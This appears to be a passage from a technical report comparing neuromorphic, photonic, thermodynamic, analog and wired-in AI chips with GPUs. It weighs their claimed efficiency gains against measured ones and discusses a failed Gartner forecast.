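| HERMES, high precision | Analog in-memory | 16.1 | 6.49 | 2.48 |
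| Nvidia H100 | GPU | 3,958 | 700 | 5.65 |

According to their ratings, Loihi 2 does nearly three times as much work per watt as the H100. Nvidia's figure assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications, and without that assumption Loihi 2's advantage is about fivefold. But matching one H100 on raw speed would take about 117 Loihi 2 chips, and the ratings don't include the energy those chips would use to communicate. HERMES, an experimental chip from IBM, loses its advantage when its calculations have to be precise.

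These figures are ratings, and results on real tasks vary more. ABI Research's *Neuromorphic Computing and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* cites a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency for Loihi 2 on some robotics tasks. The gain was much smaller for language. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to Loihi 2, replacing the usual matrix multiplications with simpler operations. Their preliminary results showed up to three times the speed and half the energy of ordinary language models on a small GPU.

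A spiking chip saves energy when most of its neurons are silent, as when a camera on a small drone sends signals only for the parts of the scene that change. It would save less in a data centre that serves hundreds of people at once, because the circuits there are always busy. Katti and colleagues expect neuromorphic chips to be used first in sensors and small robots. They think the chips are unlikely to work alongside Nvidia's GPUs in data centres soon, partly because spiking networks are still hard to train.

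### Photonic, thermodynamic, analog and wired-in chips

In a photonic processor, light passes through components that weaken it in proportion to a weight, and a detector adds up the light that arrives. In April 2025, the company Lightmatter described in *Nature* a photonic processor that ran the language model BERT, image-recognition networks and a program that plays Atari games, at close to the precision of electronic chips. Earlier photonic chips had run only simplified tests. Lightmatter reported a speed of 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second at about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion per watt, which makes it less efficient than an H100 GPU, which manages about 1.4 trillion per watt at 16 bits.

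Microsoft researchers published a different optical design in *Nature* the same year. It uses light and analog electronics to pass a signal around a loop until the signal converges to an answer. The machine they built handled networks of up to 4,096 weights. They project that a larger version would be about a hundred times as energy-efficient as leading GPUs.

Thermodynamic machines use random jitter to do arithmetic. Suppose some connected circuits have voltages x and an energy of ½xᵀAx, where A is a table of numbers set by the connections. At temperature T, the voltages fluctuate in such a way that

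average of xᵢ × xⱼ = kT × (A⁻¹)ᵢⱼ

where k is a constant of nature. Anyone who measures the fluctuations for long enough can therefore read off the inverse of A, which digital computers need many steps to work out. In 2025 Denis Melanson and colleagues at Normal Computing did this with eight circuits and tables of 8 × 8 numbers. A laptop inverts a table of that size in microseconds. The start-up Extropic claims far more, a 10,000-fold energy saving over GPUs on a simple image-generating task, but this figure comes from simulations and estimates of a future machine.

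Analog in-memory chips have run larger networks. In 2023, IBM researchers mapped a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights onto five chips with phase-change memory, with a small loss of accuracy. In 2025, Nathan Leroux and colleagues reported that a new kind of memory circuit could cut the energy used by attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, by a factor of up to 10,000. They simulated the circuit and did not run a language model on a finished chip.

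The last approach gives up flexibility by building one model's weights into the chip during manufacture, so the chip never has to fetch them from a separate memory. In February 2026, the Canadian start-up Taalas announced such a chip for Llama 3.1 8B, which generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. Because its weights are fixed, the chip can't learn abilities that Llama 3.1 8B lacks. Taalas also acknowledges some loss of quality because it stores the weights with few bits.

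| Hardware | Claimed gain | Measured gain | Task | Largest model run | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | 100 times the energy efficiency on some robotics tasks | Up to 3 times the speed, half the energy of a small GPU (preliminary) | Generating text | 370 million parameters | 2025 |
| Lightmatter's photonic processor | Nearly electronic precision | Precision confirmed on several networks; about 0.6 times an H100's rated efficiency | Language, images, Atari games | BERT | 2025, peer-reviewed |
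| Microsoft's analog optical computer | About 100 times the energy efficiency | None yet for a full-size machine | Small images, optimization | 4,096 weights | 2025, peer-reviewed |
| Normal Computing's thermodynamic circuit | Faster and less power-hungry linear algebra at larger sizes | None at this size | Random samples, matrix inversion | No neural network of useful size; 8 circuits | 2025, peer-reviewed |
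| Extropic's thermodynamic design | 10,000 times less energy | None; simulated | Generating small images | Simulated only | 2025 |
| IBM's phase-change memory chips | Up to 14 times the energy efficiency, partly estimated | Up to 12.4 TOPS per watt on the chip | Recognizing speech | 45 million weights | 2023, peer-reviewed |
| Leroux and colleagues' memory circuit | Up to 10,000 times less energy for attention | None; simulated | Generating text | Comparable to GPT-2, simulated | 2025, peer-reviewed |
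| Taalas's wired-in chip | About 10 times the speed, a tenth of the power | 17,000 tokens a second, by the company's own account | Generating text | 8 billion parameters | 2026 |

The largest claims belong to machines that don't exist yet, or to one part of a computation. Amdahl's law explains why a gain in one part can shrink so much in a whole system. If a share p of the energy goes to a task that new hardware does s times more efficiently, then

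overall gain = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If attention uses 30% of a system's energy, making it 10,000 times more efficient makes the whole system only 1.43 times more efficient. Even if attention uses 90%, the overall gain is only tenfold. The converters that turn analog signals into digital ones, and the ordinary memory beside them, often determine the overall gain.

GPUs could already do every task in the table. These machines are new, and their builders mostly chose familiar tasks to allow comparison with GPUs. The same is true of the devices that learn in hardware and of Great Sky's SOEN chips. Quantum computers are the only exception among the new hardware families, and only for special problems.

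### The forecast for 2025

When Intel introduced Pohoiki Springs in March 2020, the Wall Street Journal reported that the research firm Gartner expected neuromorphic chips to be the "predominant computing architecture" for new, advanced forms of AI by 2025 (quoted in ETCentric's *Intel to Unveil Experimental Neuromorphic Computing System*, 2020). RedShark News' *Intel is building a brain the size of a planet* adds that Gartner expected the chips to displace GPUs.

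Neuromorphic chips are still a much smaller business than GPUs. Jon Peddie Research estimates their 2025 sales at between $87 million and $340 million, according to Digital Engineering 24/7, and says they are not a replacement for GPUs. Nvidia's data-centre business took in about $115 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, more than 300 times the higher estimate.

Gartner's forecast seems odd even for its time. Converge Digest's *Intel readies Pohoiki Springs neuromorphic research chip* (2020) reported at the launch that such systems were research tools and not intended to replace conventional ones. Nor was Gartner the only optimist. An ABI Research analyst had told Communications of the ACM that he expected neuromorphic chips to grow by 135% a year from 2016 to 2022, which would multiply the market by about 170. (He also said that there was too much hype about AI in general.)

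Gartner earlier forecast that neuromorphic (brain-like) chips would replace GPUs. In its newer forecasts, which are harder to get wrong, the two are used together. Gartner's *The Future of Computing* (2025) predicts that by 2029, 70% of large organizations will use "hybrid" supercomputing platforms, which mix conventional computing with quantum, photonic and neuromorphic technologies. In its technology trends for 2026, Gartner (2025) lists neuromorphic hardware alongside GPUs as a component of such platforms.

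A failed sales forecast is weak evidence about what the chips could eventually do. It does suggest that readers should discount confident dates from analysts, especially dates given alongside a product launch.

### How much a handful of cases can prove

In all five historical cases, conventional digital machines could already do what the special hardware did, or caught up within about a decade. GPUs are a partial exception because they became the conventional hardware. The lasting gains came from hardware that many people could program for their own purposes and from algorithms that already worked on a small scale.

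Five cases are very few, though. If each new kind of hardware has the same independent chance q of giving AI an ability that conventional machines can't match, the chance of five failures is (1 − q)⁵. This stays above 5% until q reaches 45%, so even a fairly high success rate is compatible with five failures.

Only two of the five, the Mark I and the analog chips of 1990, computed with different physics. Lisp machines, Deep Blue and GPUs were digital. If only those two failures count, instead of all five, q could be as high as 78%. The cases also weren't independent, because every rival had to compete with the same rapidly improving digital chips. And they may not be representative, because people remember famous machines better than typical ones.

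Competition from conventional chips may now be weaker. Katti and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the energy efficiency of computing doubles every 1.57 years. At that rate, a special chip that was ten times as efficient as conventional chips would lose its lead in about five years. They report that the trend is flattening as digital circuits approach a practical limit of about 100 femtojoules per operation. If conventional chips improve at the 34% a year recently measured for AI supercomputers, the same lead would last about eight years, or longer if progress slows further. A new kind of chip would then have more time to attract programmers and customers than the analog chips of 1990 had.
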